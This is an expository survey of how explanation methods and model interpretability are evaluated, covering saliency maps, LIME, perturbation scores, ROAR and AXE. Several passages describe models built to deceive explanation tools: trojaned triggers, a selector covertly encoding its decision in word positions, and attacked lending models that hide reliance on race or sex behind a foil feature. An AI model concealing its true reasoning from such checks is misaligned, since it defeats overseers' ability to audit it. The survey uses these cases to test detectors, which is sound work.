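# Evaluating explanation methods and evaluating model interpretability: two families of tests and how to keep them apart

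## Explanation methods, explanations and models: what each kind of evaluation scores

Modern machine-learning models, especially neural networks, return an answer without the reasons for it. An *explanation method* is a procedure that tries to supply those reasons. It takes a model, and usually one input, and returns an *explanation*, such as a picture of the pixels that mattered, a short list of words or a description of some internal part of the model. Researchers have built many such methods and want to know how good they are. They also want to know whether one model is easier to understand than another, which is a question about *model interpretability*, meaning how far a person can understand or predict what a model does. Researchers tend to call both kinds of evaluation "evaluating interpretability", and both often produce a number computed from the same picture.

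*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) includes one such picture, a heatmap for an image classifier and the class "gazelle". The brighter a pixel, the more the classifier's gazelle score would react to a tiny change there. The bright pixels only roughly match the regions a person would pick out, and many of them look randomly scattered. Smilkov and colleagues say they cannot tell in advance where this speckle comes from. The network may really base its decision on stray pixels all over the image, or the heatmap may be a poor record of a network that decides in some more sensible way.

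The picture raises two questions that merely scoring the heatmap as "messy" doesn't answer: whether the heatmap shows what the classifier used, and whether a person can make sense of what it used. If the speckle is an artefact, the explanation method needs repair and the heatmap is no evidence against the network. If the speckle reflects what the classifier used, the method worked, but people will struggle to follow this network.

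### Three ways to make a heatmap

The next three methods are all *post-hoc*, which means they work on a finished model from outside. Each produces an *attribution*, which gives each input feature a number for its importance to one output.

The gradient map is the simplest. An image classifier computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ given an image $x$, and picks the class with the highest score. The map is the derivative of one class's score with respect to the pixels, $M_c(x) = \partial S_c(x)/\partial x$. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) presented it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* as an "image-specific class saliency map". A feature can matter greatly to the score and still have a small derivative because the score has levelled off at that image, a known weakness called saturation.

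SmoothGrad starts from a different suspicion about the speckle. Smilkov and colleagues took one pixel and followed its derivative while they moved the image along a line so short that the first and last images look the same to a person. The network classified every image on the way correctly, yet the derivative swung sharply. A gradient at a single point therefore carries a lot of meaningless local variation, and their remedy is to average the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

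$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well for most images, and that using more than 50 copies made little difference.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) never looks inside the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut an image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, grey out random subsets of the patches and record the model's output for each altered image. They then fit a small linear model $g$ to those outputs, giving more weight to images close to the original. The weights of $g$ are the explanation. Formally, LIME picks

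$$\xi(x) = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the model $f$ in the neighbourhood $\pi_x$ of the input, and $\Omega$ grows with the complexity of $g$, so that the reader gets, say, ten weights and not several hundred. The word "interpretable" in LIME's name belongs to $g$. Ten highlighted patches are easy to read whatever network lies behind them, which makes the legibility of an explanation a third thing, distinct from its accuracy and from the interpretability of the model. The patches also limit what the method can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images "retro": no list of present and absent patches can explain that.

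### Li and colleagues' two groups of tests

The survey *Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) presents the distinction as a taxonomy. It uses "interpretation algorithms" for what this report calls explanation methods. It defines a method as *trustworthy* if it "properly reveals the underlying rationale of a model making decisions". The definition includes "properly" because a method is usually separate from the model and can produce explanations unrelated to it. The requirement covers only the information the method provides, so a heatmap of input pixels can be trustworthy without explaining the inner layers.

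Li and colleagues borrow their definition of interpretability from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), which defines it as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Li and colleagues add "(of the model)" after "ability", which limits the definition to models. The original wording covers explanations as well. Doshi-Velez and Kim discuss the interpretability of machine-learning systems generally, and for simplified experiments with people they want an evaluation that depends only on the quality of the explanation, whether that explanation is the model itself or a post-hoc account of a black box. The change is useful, but a reader who knows only the original wording could cite it for either kind of test, which is probably one source of the confusion between the two.

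The meaning of "understandable" is less settled than the definition suggests. Li and colleagues illustrate it by applying one trustworthy explanation method to two image classifiers. The heatmaps highlight parts of the object for one classifier, and the background or an accompanying object for the other. They count the first classifier as easier to understand. That seems too quick, because people can easily understand a rule they would never use themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurs in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those belong to the atheism class. No person would decide that way, but anyone can understand the rule. The survey *Causal Interpretability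 for Machine Learning* (2020) lists several rival definitions of interpretability, including how consistently a person can predict the model's decisions. The text classifier might do rather well by that definition, though it does badly by the standard Li and colleagues use in their example. Agreement with human reasoning and predictability are different properties, so anyone testing models has to choose which one to measure.

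The taxonomy itself sorts eleven evaluations. Seven test explanation methods and four test models.

| What it tests | Evaluation | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Perturbation | Remove the features ranked highest (or lowest) first and track how fast the model's predicted probability falls |
| Method | Randomising parameters | Overwrite some of the network's weights with random values and see whether the explanation changes |
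| Method | BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods) | Paste objects into photographs of scenes, train models on the result, and check the importance rankings against those the construction implies |
| Method | Trojaning | Train a model to react to a planted trigger, such as a yellow square, and see whether the heatmap marks it |
| Method | Infidelity and sensitivity | Compare the output change that an attribution implies with the actual change; measure how far the explanation moves when the input moves slightly |
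| Method | ExpO fidelity and stability | Measure how closely LIME's small model, or a variant's, tracks the real one near an input, and how much the explanation varies between neighbouring inputs |
| Method | Sensitivity to hyperparameters | Change the method's own settings and see whether the explanation changes |
| Model | Network Dissection | Count the internal units whose activity overlaps with labelled concepts such as colours, textures and objects |
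| Model | Pointing Game | Check whether the explanation falls on the annotated object |
| Model | Consensus | Compare one model's explanation with a vote over the explanations of many models |
| Model | Out-of-distribution samples | Show models and people images unlike the training data and compare their errors |

Experiments with people are not in the table because Li and colleagues think such experiments can serve either purpose, sometimes in the same study.

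They also put the two groups in order. A researcher must establish that a method is trustworthy before comparing models through its explanations, because with an untrustworthy method, they write, the comparison makes no sense. The row on randomised parameters shows why. Some methods return much the same heatmap after large changes to the network's weights. Such a method will return similar heatmaps for two quite different networks, and their equal scores will reflect the photograph and contain no information about the networks. The rule doesn't apply to the table's row on out-of-distribution samples, because that comparison looks only at errors and uses no explanation method.

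### The four things a score depends on

Every evaluation in the table that uses explanations yields a score with four inputs:

$$\text{score} = S(E, f, D, R)$$

Here $E$ is the explanation method, $f$ the model, $D$ the data, and $R$ the *reference* with which the experimenter compares the explanation. In a *method test*, the experimenter keeps $f$ and $D$ fixed, varies $E$, and uses the behaviour of $f$ as the reference. In a *model test*, the experimenter keeps $E$ and $D$ fixed, varies $f$, and uses human understanding as the reference, in the form of outlines drawn by people, concept labels or people's own predictions.

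Some rows fit less well than others. In BAM and trojaning, the reference is a planted answer, which represents the model's behaviour only if training worked as intended. Stability tests compare an explanation with one the same method gives for a neighbouring input or under another setting, so they involve the model's behaviour only indirectly. Consensus is a model test, but its reference is a vote of other networks, which may or may not be related to human understanding.

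The notation helps explain why a score changed. Suppose the gazelle heatmap overlaps with a hand-drawn outline of the animal by 0.4, and a researcher raises the overlap to 0.6. The researcher could average over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, which changes $E$, or retrain the network on noisy images, which changes $f$. Smilkov and colleagues tried both. Each gave cleaner heatmaps, and the two together gave the most coherent heatmaps of the four combinations. If only $E$ has changed, the higher score gives no new information about the network, which is the same as before. If only $f$ has changed, the new network may rely more on the animal, or it may rely on the same things as the old one and merely have better-behaved gradients. The overlap score is 0.6 in every case, so it doesn't show which of these changes occurred.

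Their main comparison of methods also mixes the two families of tests. They had no ground truth, so they followed earlier work and judged by eye whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad gave consistently more coherent maps than the plain gradient and than Integrated Gradients, a method that sums gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. In the notation, they varied $E$ but took human expectation as $R$. A procedure that traced the outline of the animal and ignored the network would have come out ahead in this comparison. The result is therefore evidence that SmoothGrad's maps look right to people. The experiment on fluctuating derivatives is a better argument that they are more accurate. SmoothGrad also helped most on images with a uniform background, so its advantage could have been smaller on a different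 set of photographs.

Fixing the reference as "the model's behaviour" still leaves a good deal open. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write a whole class of method tests in one form:

$$\mathrm{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu_{x,e}}\big[\ell_{x,e}(\omega; s)\big]$$

An evaluator takes an explanation $e$ of the output at $x$ and draws comparison inputs from a distribution $\nu$. A rule $\ell$ grades the model's score $s$ at each of these inputs against its score at $x$, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the grades, usually by taking the mean. The formula does not include human opinion. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in this form and prove that such criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that an explanation is neither accurate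 nor inaccurate until someone specifies what it is supposed to mean. Highlighted words, for example, can mean that the decision depends on those words or that those words alone would be enough to produce it, and one may be true without the other. They call faithfulness a "common though incompletely specified" relation and use the explanation's purpose to specify it further. If the explanation is for a letter that must give a refused borrower the principal reasons for the refusal, that purpose determines some of what was left unspecified, but not all of it.

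### Faithfulness, plausibility and the other words in use

Terms vary from paper to paper, but the most useful pair comes from natural-language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use *faithfulness* for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, and *plausibility* for how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no cause to doubt it and the decision has legal consequences.

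From this they derive two rules for testing faithfulness that many published evaluations break. The first is that people should not rate the explanations, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. The second is that human-provided labels should not be used as the right answer, because a method must explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and the labels mark what the model should have used. An overlap score against hand-drawn outlines, however precise, is therefore not a suitable test of an explanation method.

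Evidence that people work better with explanations doesn't show that the explanations reflect the model's reasoning, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they accept the model's answer more often when it is right and perform better. The system helps them even though its highlights have no connection to the model's reasoning.

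Later that year, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found a gap in the accepted definition of faithfulness. They looked at text models with two parts: a selector picks some of the words, and a predictor decides from those words alone. The field accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably saw nothing else. But the selector can make the decision itself and signal it to the predictor through its choice of words, for example by picking words near the beginning for one class and near the end for the other. To check for this, they trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words. On the IMDB dataset, it recovered the decisions of one such model 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. This shows that the accepted definition did not rule out a predictor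 using the positions, though, as they point out, it does not prove that this one did.

The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because each test is a proxy with its own assumptions and the results vary with the task and the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that most authors still define faithfulness informally or through particular tests. *XALIGN* (2026), which takes the user's perspective, treats faithfulness as necessary but argues that it does not guarantee an explanation people can act on. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a judgment of how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. This would complicate the ordering rule, since a method could then be faithful enough for one of the two models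 being compared but not for the other.

*Fidelity* is mostly a synonym of faithfulness, but when the explanation is itself a small model, like LIME's $g$, it can mean more narrowly how well the small model reproduces the large model's outputs. *Trust* is easier to misread because it has several meanings. Ribeiro and colleagues separate trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once in use. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, asks what trust in a model would consist of. If it is confidence that the model performs well, accuracy is enough to justify it and interpretability adds nothing. It might instead be a feeling of ease, or a willingness to hand over control, in which case it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Li and colleagues use *trustworthiness* for a property of the explanation method, not the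 model. LIME's account of the newsgroup classifier is credible, which is why nobody should trust the classifier.

*Transparency* is the hardest term to classify. Li and colleagues group the many virtues that earlier authors wanted explanations to have. They place plausibility under human understanding, fidelity and faithfulness under trustworthiness, and fairness and privacy under constraints on the model. They place transparency in two groups, once as related to trustworthiness and once as dependent on the model's underlying rationale. Lipton treats transparency as a property of models and contrasts it with post-hoc explanation, which may convey useful information without showing how the model works.

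Lipton distinguishes three senses of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Lipton warns that this meaning can be fragile, since the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of age or weak immunity. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably reaches a unique solution. A model can be transparent in one sense but not another. Linear models have algorithmic transparency, but one with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and Lipton argues that a large enough linear model or a deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He concludes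 that interpretability is not a single concept, and that anyone who claims it for a model should first say which sense they mean.

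## Testing an explanation by changing the input

A *perturbation test* alters some features of the input and checks whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies. For example, if a heatmap correctly marks the pixels the classifier relied on, destroying those pixels should change its output. The test uses no human labels, so it follows both of Jacovi and Goldberg's rules. Most numerical comparisons of attribution methods use some version of it.

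Anyone running such a test has to decide which features to alter, what to put in their place, and which change in the output counts in the explanation's favour. Published tests differ on all of these, and a model with three inputs is enough to show how much the choices matter:

$$f(x) = 0.8\,\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.2\,x_3$$

The input to explain is $(1,1,1)$, where the output is 1, and removing a feature means setting it to 0. The first two features are substitutes, like two words of praise in one film review. Either one alone keeps the first term at 0.8.

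| Features removed | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 1.0 |
| $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 1.0 |
| $x_3$ | 0.8 |
| $x_3$ and one of $x_1$, $x_2$ | 0.8 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.2 |
| all three | 0 |

### Deleting features in order of importance

A deletion test uses only an attribution's ranking of the features. The experimenter removes features one at a time, starting with the top-ranked, and runs the model after each removal. Plotting the model's probability for the class it originally predicted against the number of features removed gives a curve, which is summarised by the area under it (AUC). With a good ranking the curve drops early, so a smaller area is better. This order is called MoRF ("most relevant first"). In the opposite order, LeRF ("least relevant first"), the curve should stay high until near the end, so a larger area is better.

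Li and colleagues describe the two orders as having the same objective, and researchers usually report them together, but they can favor different explanations. Suppose one explanation of the small model ranks the features $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and another ranks them $x_1, x_3, x_2$. When the most relevant features are removed first, the first ranking gives outputs of 1, 1, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.55, and the second gives 1, 1, 0.8 and 0, which average 0.7. The first ranking does better because a lower average is better in this order. When the least relevant features are removed first, a higher average is better, and the second ranking does better with 0.7 against 0.65. The first ranking puts both substitutes at the top, so removing the top two features lowers the output the most. The second ranking separates the substitutes, which preserves the output for longer when features are removed from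 the bottom.

The *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC), which Samek and colleagues proposed for heatmaps, averages the drop in the score instead of its height:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}_L = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\mathbb{E}\big[s(x) - s(x^{(k)})\big]$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for the class it originally chose, and $x^{(k)}$ is the input after the experimenter overwrites the $k$ top-ranked features. Samek and colleagues overwrote image regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, so the formula takes an average $\mathbb{E}$ over the random draws. A larger value of the measure is better.

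Which ranking scores higher can depend on the number of steps $L$. After one step in the small model, a ranking that starts with $x_3$ has an AOPC of 0.1, while one that starts with $x_1$ has 0, because removing $x_1$ alone does not change the output. Over all three steps, the ranking $x_3, x_1, x_2$ scores 0.35 and $x_1, x_2, x_3$ scores 0.45. Language researchers also use "AOPC" for the average drop at a single cut-off, such as 20 per cent of the words, so two papers that report AOPC may have computed different quantities.

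*Insertion* reverses the procedure: the experimenter starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores pixels from the top of the ranking down. A faster recovery of the score indicates a better ranking. In every variant, the curve is a way to compare rankings for one fixed model. Networks react differently to damaged images, so a steeper curve for one network than for another is not evidence of better explanations.

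### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Some explanations are just a set of features with no ranking, such as a few highlighted words. For these, DeYoung and colleagues proposed a pair of scores. Write $R$ for the highlighted set, $x^{R}$ for the input with only $R$ kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input with $R$ deleted:

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

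Sufficiency is the drop when the model is given only the highlighted words, so lower is better. The name is awkward because a low "sufficiency" means the words suffice. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the model is given everything except the highlighted words, so higher is better. To score an attribution, an experimenter turns it into a set by taking the top-ranked features. DeYoung and colleagues average each score over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words so that the result doesn't depend on one cut-off.

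In the small model, the scores come out as follows.

| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| $\{x_1\}$ | 0.2 | 0 |
| $\{x_3\}$ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| $\{x_1, x_2\}$ | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| $\{x_1, x_3\}$ | 0 | 0.2 |

Among the single features, $x_1$ scores best on sufficiency and $x_3$ on comprehensiveness. Both scores are correct. The model still reaches 0.8 with $x_1$ alone, but removing $x_1$ doesn't lower the output, because $x_2$ can replace it. The conflict remains when the explanation is longer. Of the two pairs in the table, $\{x_1, x_3\}$ is better on sufficiency and $\{x_1, x_2\}$ on comprehensiveness. A researcher who reports only one score has therefore already chosen whether the highlighted words mean "these were enough" or "the decision needed these".

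### Infidelity

Rankings and sets discard the sizes of the attributions. Doubling every number in an attribution leaves its deletion curve unchanged. *Infidelity*, from Yeh and colleagues, tests the numbers themselves. It treats the attribution $\phi$ as a forecast of how far the score will fall when the experimenter subtracts a perturbation $I$ from the input, and takes the average squared error of that forecast:

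$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower is better. The distribution $\mu$, from which the perturbations come, is the experimenter's choice.

One attribution for the small model, $(0, 0, 0.2)$, lists how much the output drops when each feature is removed alone. Another, $(0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$, consists of *Shapley values*, which are computed by adding the features one at a time, recording how much each raises the output, and averaging over all possible orders. The popular explanation method SHAP estimates values of this kind. If $\mu$ removes one feature at a time, the first attribution has an infidelity of 0 and the second about 0.11. If $\mu$ picks equally among all seven ways of removing one or more features, the first has about 0.18 and the second about 0.09. Which attribution has the lower infidelity therefore depends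 on $\mu$, even when the formula, the model and the attributions stay the same.

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) write ten perturbation scores in one notation, including infidelity (which they define as a correlation) and the deletion and insertion curves, and prove that a single attribution can be optimal on all ten at once. The proof assumes an attribution whose summed values track the effect of removal for every collection of feature sets. No such attribution exists for the small model, so the proof does not contradict the points above. Removing $x_3$ alone has a larger effect than removing $x_2$ alone, so $x_3$ would need the larger value, but removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ has a larger effect than removing $x_1$ and $x_3$, so $x_2$ would also need the larger value. The assumption does hold for a model in which every feature adds a fixed positive amount regardless of the others,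 but few people need an explanation method for such a model. Guo and colleagues also train a neural network to produce attributions, and report the best overall result on the ten scores across 12 tasks. Because they used the same ten scores to filter its training examples, the result mainly shows that a network can learn to do well on them.

### Unnatural inputs and retraining

If the 10% of a photograph's pixels ranked most important are replaced with noise, the image is unlike anything the classifier was trained on. The classifier's confidence may then collapse because those pixels mattered or simply because the image is strange, and a deletion curve can't distinguish the two causes.

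Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replace a share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with an uninformative value, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because this network is trained only on altered images, missing pixels are not unfamiliar input. If its accuracy falls more than it does when random pixels are removed, the method found pixels that carry information about the class.

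Across several large image datasets, many popular methods ranked pixels no better than chance. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did better, and both combine the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. Plain SmoothGrad did not beat chance, although it had beaten the simple gradient in the comparison by eye.

Li and colleagues object that retraining helps explain how a given architecture learns features, but contributes less to explaining one trained model after the fact. They also say it takes too much computation to be practical. Their main objection seems right. Suppose two features are exact copies of each other in the data and the trained model uses only the first. An explanation that names the first feature is correct. But if we remove that feature everywhere and retrain, the new model will learn from the copy and lose no accuracy, so ROAR scores the correct explanation as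 worthless. In the notation $S(E, f, D, R)$, the retrained network is a different $f$, and the score now depends on what the data allow any network to learn.

Retraining also introduces a new problem. If a method removes exactly the region containing the animal, the hole has the animal's shape, and a network trained on such images can learn to recognise the hole. Jacovi and Goldberg's selector could similarly encode its decision in the positions of the words it picked. As a test of whether a heatmap accurately describes the original network, ROAR therefore removes one confounder but adds at least one other. It is still informative about which pixels are redundant in a dataset.

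### How the filler decides the winner

Short of retraining, an experimenter has to put something where the removed feature was. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, tested how much that choice matters. They took a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT, with 86.4 per cent accuracy on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and compared three attribution methods for it:

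- *Leave-one-out* deletes a word and records the change in the prediction.
- *Marg* replaces the word with the words BERT considers likely in that position and averages over them.
- *HEDGE* scores a stretch of text by overwriting all the other words with a blank padding symbol and measuring how far the prediction then lies from the decision boundary.

They then scored the three methods with AOPC and AUC. In their main set-up they changed a fifth of the words, and they also varied the kind of change. The arrows show whether higher or lower scores are better.

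| Method | Delete: AOPC ↑ | Delete: AUC ↓ | Replace: AOPC ↑ | Replace: AUC ↓ | Pad: AOPC ↑ | Pad: AUC ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.526 | 0.378 | 0.666 | 0.935 | 0.896 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.588 | 0.391 | 0.617 | 0.928 | 0.874 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.638 | 0.324 | 0.702 | 0.978 | 0.984 |

Leave-one-out ranks first when the test deletes words, Marg when it replaces them with likely alternatives, and HEDGE, which is last in the first four columns, when it uses padding. Each method ranks first in the test that most resembles its own procedure. Ju and colleagues explain that this happens because a perturbation test is itself an attribution method. A deletion test that removes a single word, for example, is exactly leave-one-out. They argue that the test measures how similar two attribution methods are, and conclude that nobody should use it to rank methods.

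The padding columns are weaker evidence than they look, because the experimenters padded the *unimportant* words there but changed the important ones in the other columns. Both the filler and the question being tested therefore changed. HEDGE may have won partly because keeping the important words is a different test from removing them, just as sufficiency differs from comprehensiveness. The cleanest comparison is between leave-one-out and Marg under deletion and replacement. Their order reverses on both scores, although one margin is only 0.013 and all the numbers come from one classifier and one dataset.

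The argument also doesn't fully support the conclusion. Leave-one-out directly measures what the model does when a word is removed, so a good explanation should agree with it if that is exactly what the reader wants to know. The experiment does show that we can't say which of these methods is most faithful until we specify how the input is changed.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) give a more general version of the complaint in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. For any test that measures how well an attribution predicts the model's output at artificial points around an input, one can define a method that picks the attribution with the smallest error for each input, and that method will score best. With squared error and random noise around the input, this method is a form of LIME. As the noise shrinks, it approaches the plain gradient, and with a suitable sampling of switched-off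 features it becomes SHAP. The argument fits infidelity well. Rawal and colleagues also apply it to other perturbation scores, where it fits less well because a score that uses only the top-ranked features never compares attribution values with changes in output.

### Which claim the explanation stands for

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the dispute over sufficiency and comprehensiveness is about meaning, although it looks like a dispute about measurement, as does the one over deletion and replacement. They rewrite eight criteria in a general formula that consists of comparison inputs, a grading rule and a way to combine the grades. The criteria fall into three groups.

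| Group | What the criteria reward | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The attribution values predict, or rise and fall with, the changes in the score | Infidelity; faithfulness correlation (the correlation between summed attributions and score drops over random feature sets) |
| Dependence | Disturbing the marked features moves the score | Comprehensiveness; AOPC; PGI (average size of the change when the top-ranked features receive noise) |
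| Retained support and invariance | The marked features alone support the score, or disturbing the others leaves it unchanged | Sufficiency; insertion; PGU (the same as PGI for the features outside the top ranks; lower is better) |

Writing the tests this way shows small differences between them. Comprehensiveness and AOPC use the same grading rule and differ only in the comparison inputs. In PGI, a rise in the score counts for the explanation as much as a fall does, while in comprehensiveness a rise counts against it.

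To show that the groups can conflict, Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four on-off features, in which switching a feature on never lowers the score. They compare three attributions by infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Each attribution scores best on one of the three measures, and the one with an infidelity of exactly 0 scores worst on the other two. The groups can therefore conflict even in a model that behaves normally, if the effects of its features depend on one another.

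Shanklin and colleagues then consider three possible sources of such disagreement. People may hold rival ideas of faithfulness, as they do of fairness; they may share an idea but fill in its details differently for different uses; or they may agree on both and measure with different errors. The team favors the second. All eight criteria check the explanation against the model's scores, so they share a standard of accuracy. Each rewritten criterion reproduces the original ranking exactly, so the differences lie in what the criteria define, not in measurement error. The team therefore calls faithfulness incompletely specified, which means a researcher should justify the choice of a score for a particular use rather than look for the one correct score.

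The general formula covers only criteria that grade an explanation by the model's outputs, so the first step of that argument, that the criteria share outputs as their standard, is partly built in. The formula excludes the rival view that a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge this rival and limit their conclusion to attributions and highlighted features. They also leave open whether the choice of filler, which Ju and colleagues manipulated, is part of the explanation's meaning or a source of measurement error. For a film review it could be either, because deleting a word and swapping it for a likely alternative can address different questions a reader might have or be rough attempts at the same one.

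Shanklin and colleagues take as their test case the letter that United States law requires lenders to send to a refused borrower. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the principal reasons to give in the letter. It groups the model's inputs into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant, and divides the difference in score among the factors using a version of Shapley values. The factors with the largest shares go into the letter. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure is equivalent to ranking possible letters by a form of faithfulness correlation, and then look for reasons to accept or reject two of the choices made in the procedure.

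Choosing the reference applicant is the easier decision. The letter explains why the lender refused an application it might have approved, and it should help people see where they fell short. Both are reasons to use a reference just over the approval line. One of the example methods in the official interpretation of the rules also supports this choice, since it compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

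Factors that act together are harder to rank. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley division assigns 2 to each interacting factor, so a letter with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the lender's record of credit use contained an error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

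This seems to support ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone, but that rule fails when a penalty applies if *either* of two factors is bad. If both are bad, changing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit, just as removing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone does nothing in the small model. The regulations don't resolve this, because they require accurate reasons but no account of how much each contributed. Shanklin and colleagues offer no replacement rule, so their framework narrows the choice of test in this case but doesn't settle it.

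### Rebuilding the predictions from the explanation

Another family of tests uses real data instead of artificial inputs near the one being explained. If an explanation describes how a model behaves, it should be possible to predict the model's outputs from it, and the experimenter can check those predictions.

Rawal and colleagues built AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation) on this idea, for tabular data and models with a yes-or-no output. For each row, AXE takes the $n$ features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the $k$ other rows most similar on those features. It averages the model's predictions for those rows to guess the model's prediction for the original row. The score is the share of correct guesses. Each row has its own set of features, so the test applies to individual explanations, and AXE only uses the model's predictions for rows already in the data.

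A synthetic example shows AXE's advantage over noise-based scores such as PGI. Rawal and colleagues place four clusters of points at the corners of a square, and their model outputs 1 exactly when the first coordinate is positive. For a point in the upper right, the correct explanation is the first coordinate. PGI is zero for both the correct and the incorrect explanation until the noise is wide enough to move the point across the boundary, and by then many of the noisy points lie outside the clusters. AXE ranks the correct explanation higher for every neighbourhood size they tried, because points with a similar first coordinate all receive the output 1, while points with a similar second coordinate are split about evenly between the two outputs.

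Rawal and colleagues also tested AXE on models built to mislead explanation methods. An existing attack produces models that base their decisions on a protected attribute, such as race or sex, but cause LIME or SHAP to rank a harmless "foil" feature as the most important. They built ten such models from three datasets on lending and criminal justice, and checked whether each score ranked explanations with the protected attribute on top above those with a foil on top. PGI failed on three of the ten and PGU on seven. On one lending model, PGI gave the true explanation 0.032 and the foil 0.148. AXE ranked the explanations correctly for all ten, with scores of 0.955 to 1 for the protected attribute and 0.68 to 0.765 for the foils.

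The result is impressive but slightly overstates how good AXE is. AXE measures whether a feature *predicts* the model's output across the data, not whether the model *uses* it. In the earlier example, two features are exact copies of each other and the model uses only the first. An explanation naming the unused copy gets the same AXE score as the correct one. A perturbation test can tell them apart because it creates an unnatural input in which the copies differ. A foil that was a close proxy for the protected attribute would therefore have been a much harder test for AXE. Choosing between the two families involves a trade-off, because staying with natural inputs means giving up the evidence that separates correlated features. Experimenters can avoid this trade-off only where they control what the model uses, as they try to do in tests with planted answers.

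Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use the whole explanation where AXE uses only the top features. They turn the output of a method into one curve $c_j$ per feature, showing how much each value of that feature raises or lowers the prediction, and add up the curves:

$$g(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_{j} c_j(x_j)$$

The only fitted parameter is the constant $\alpha_0$, so fitting can't make up for a poor explanation. The score is the $R^2$ between $g$ and the model's own predictions on unseen data, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average prediction.

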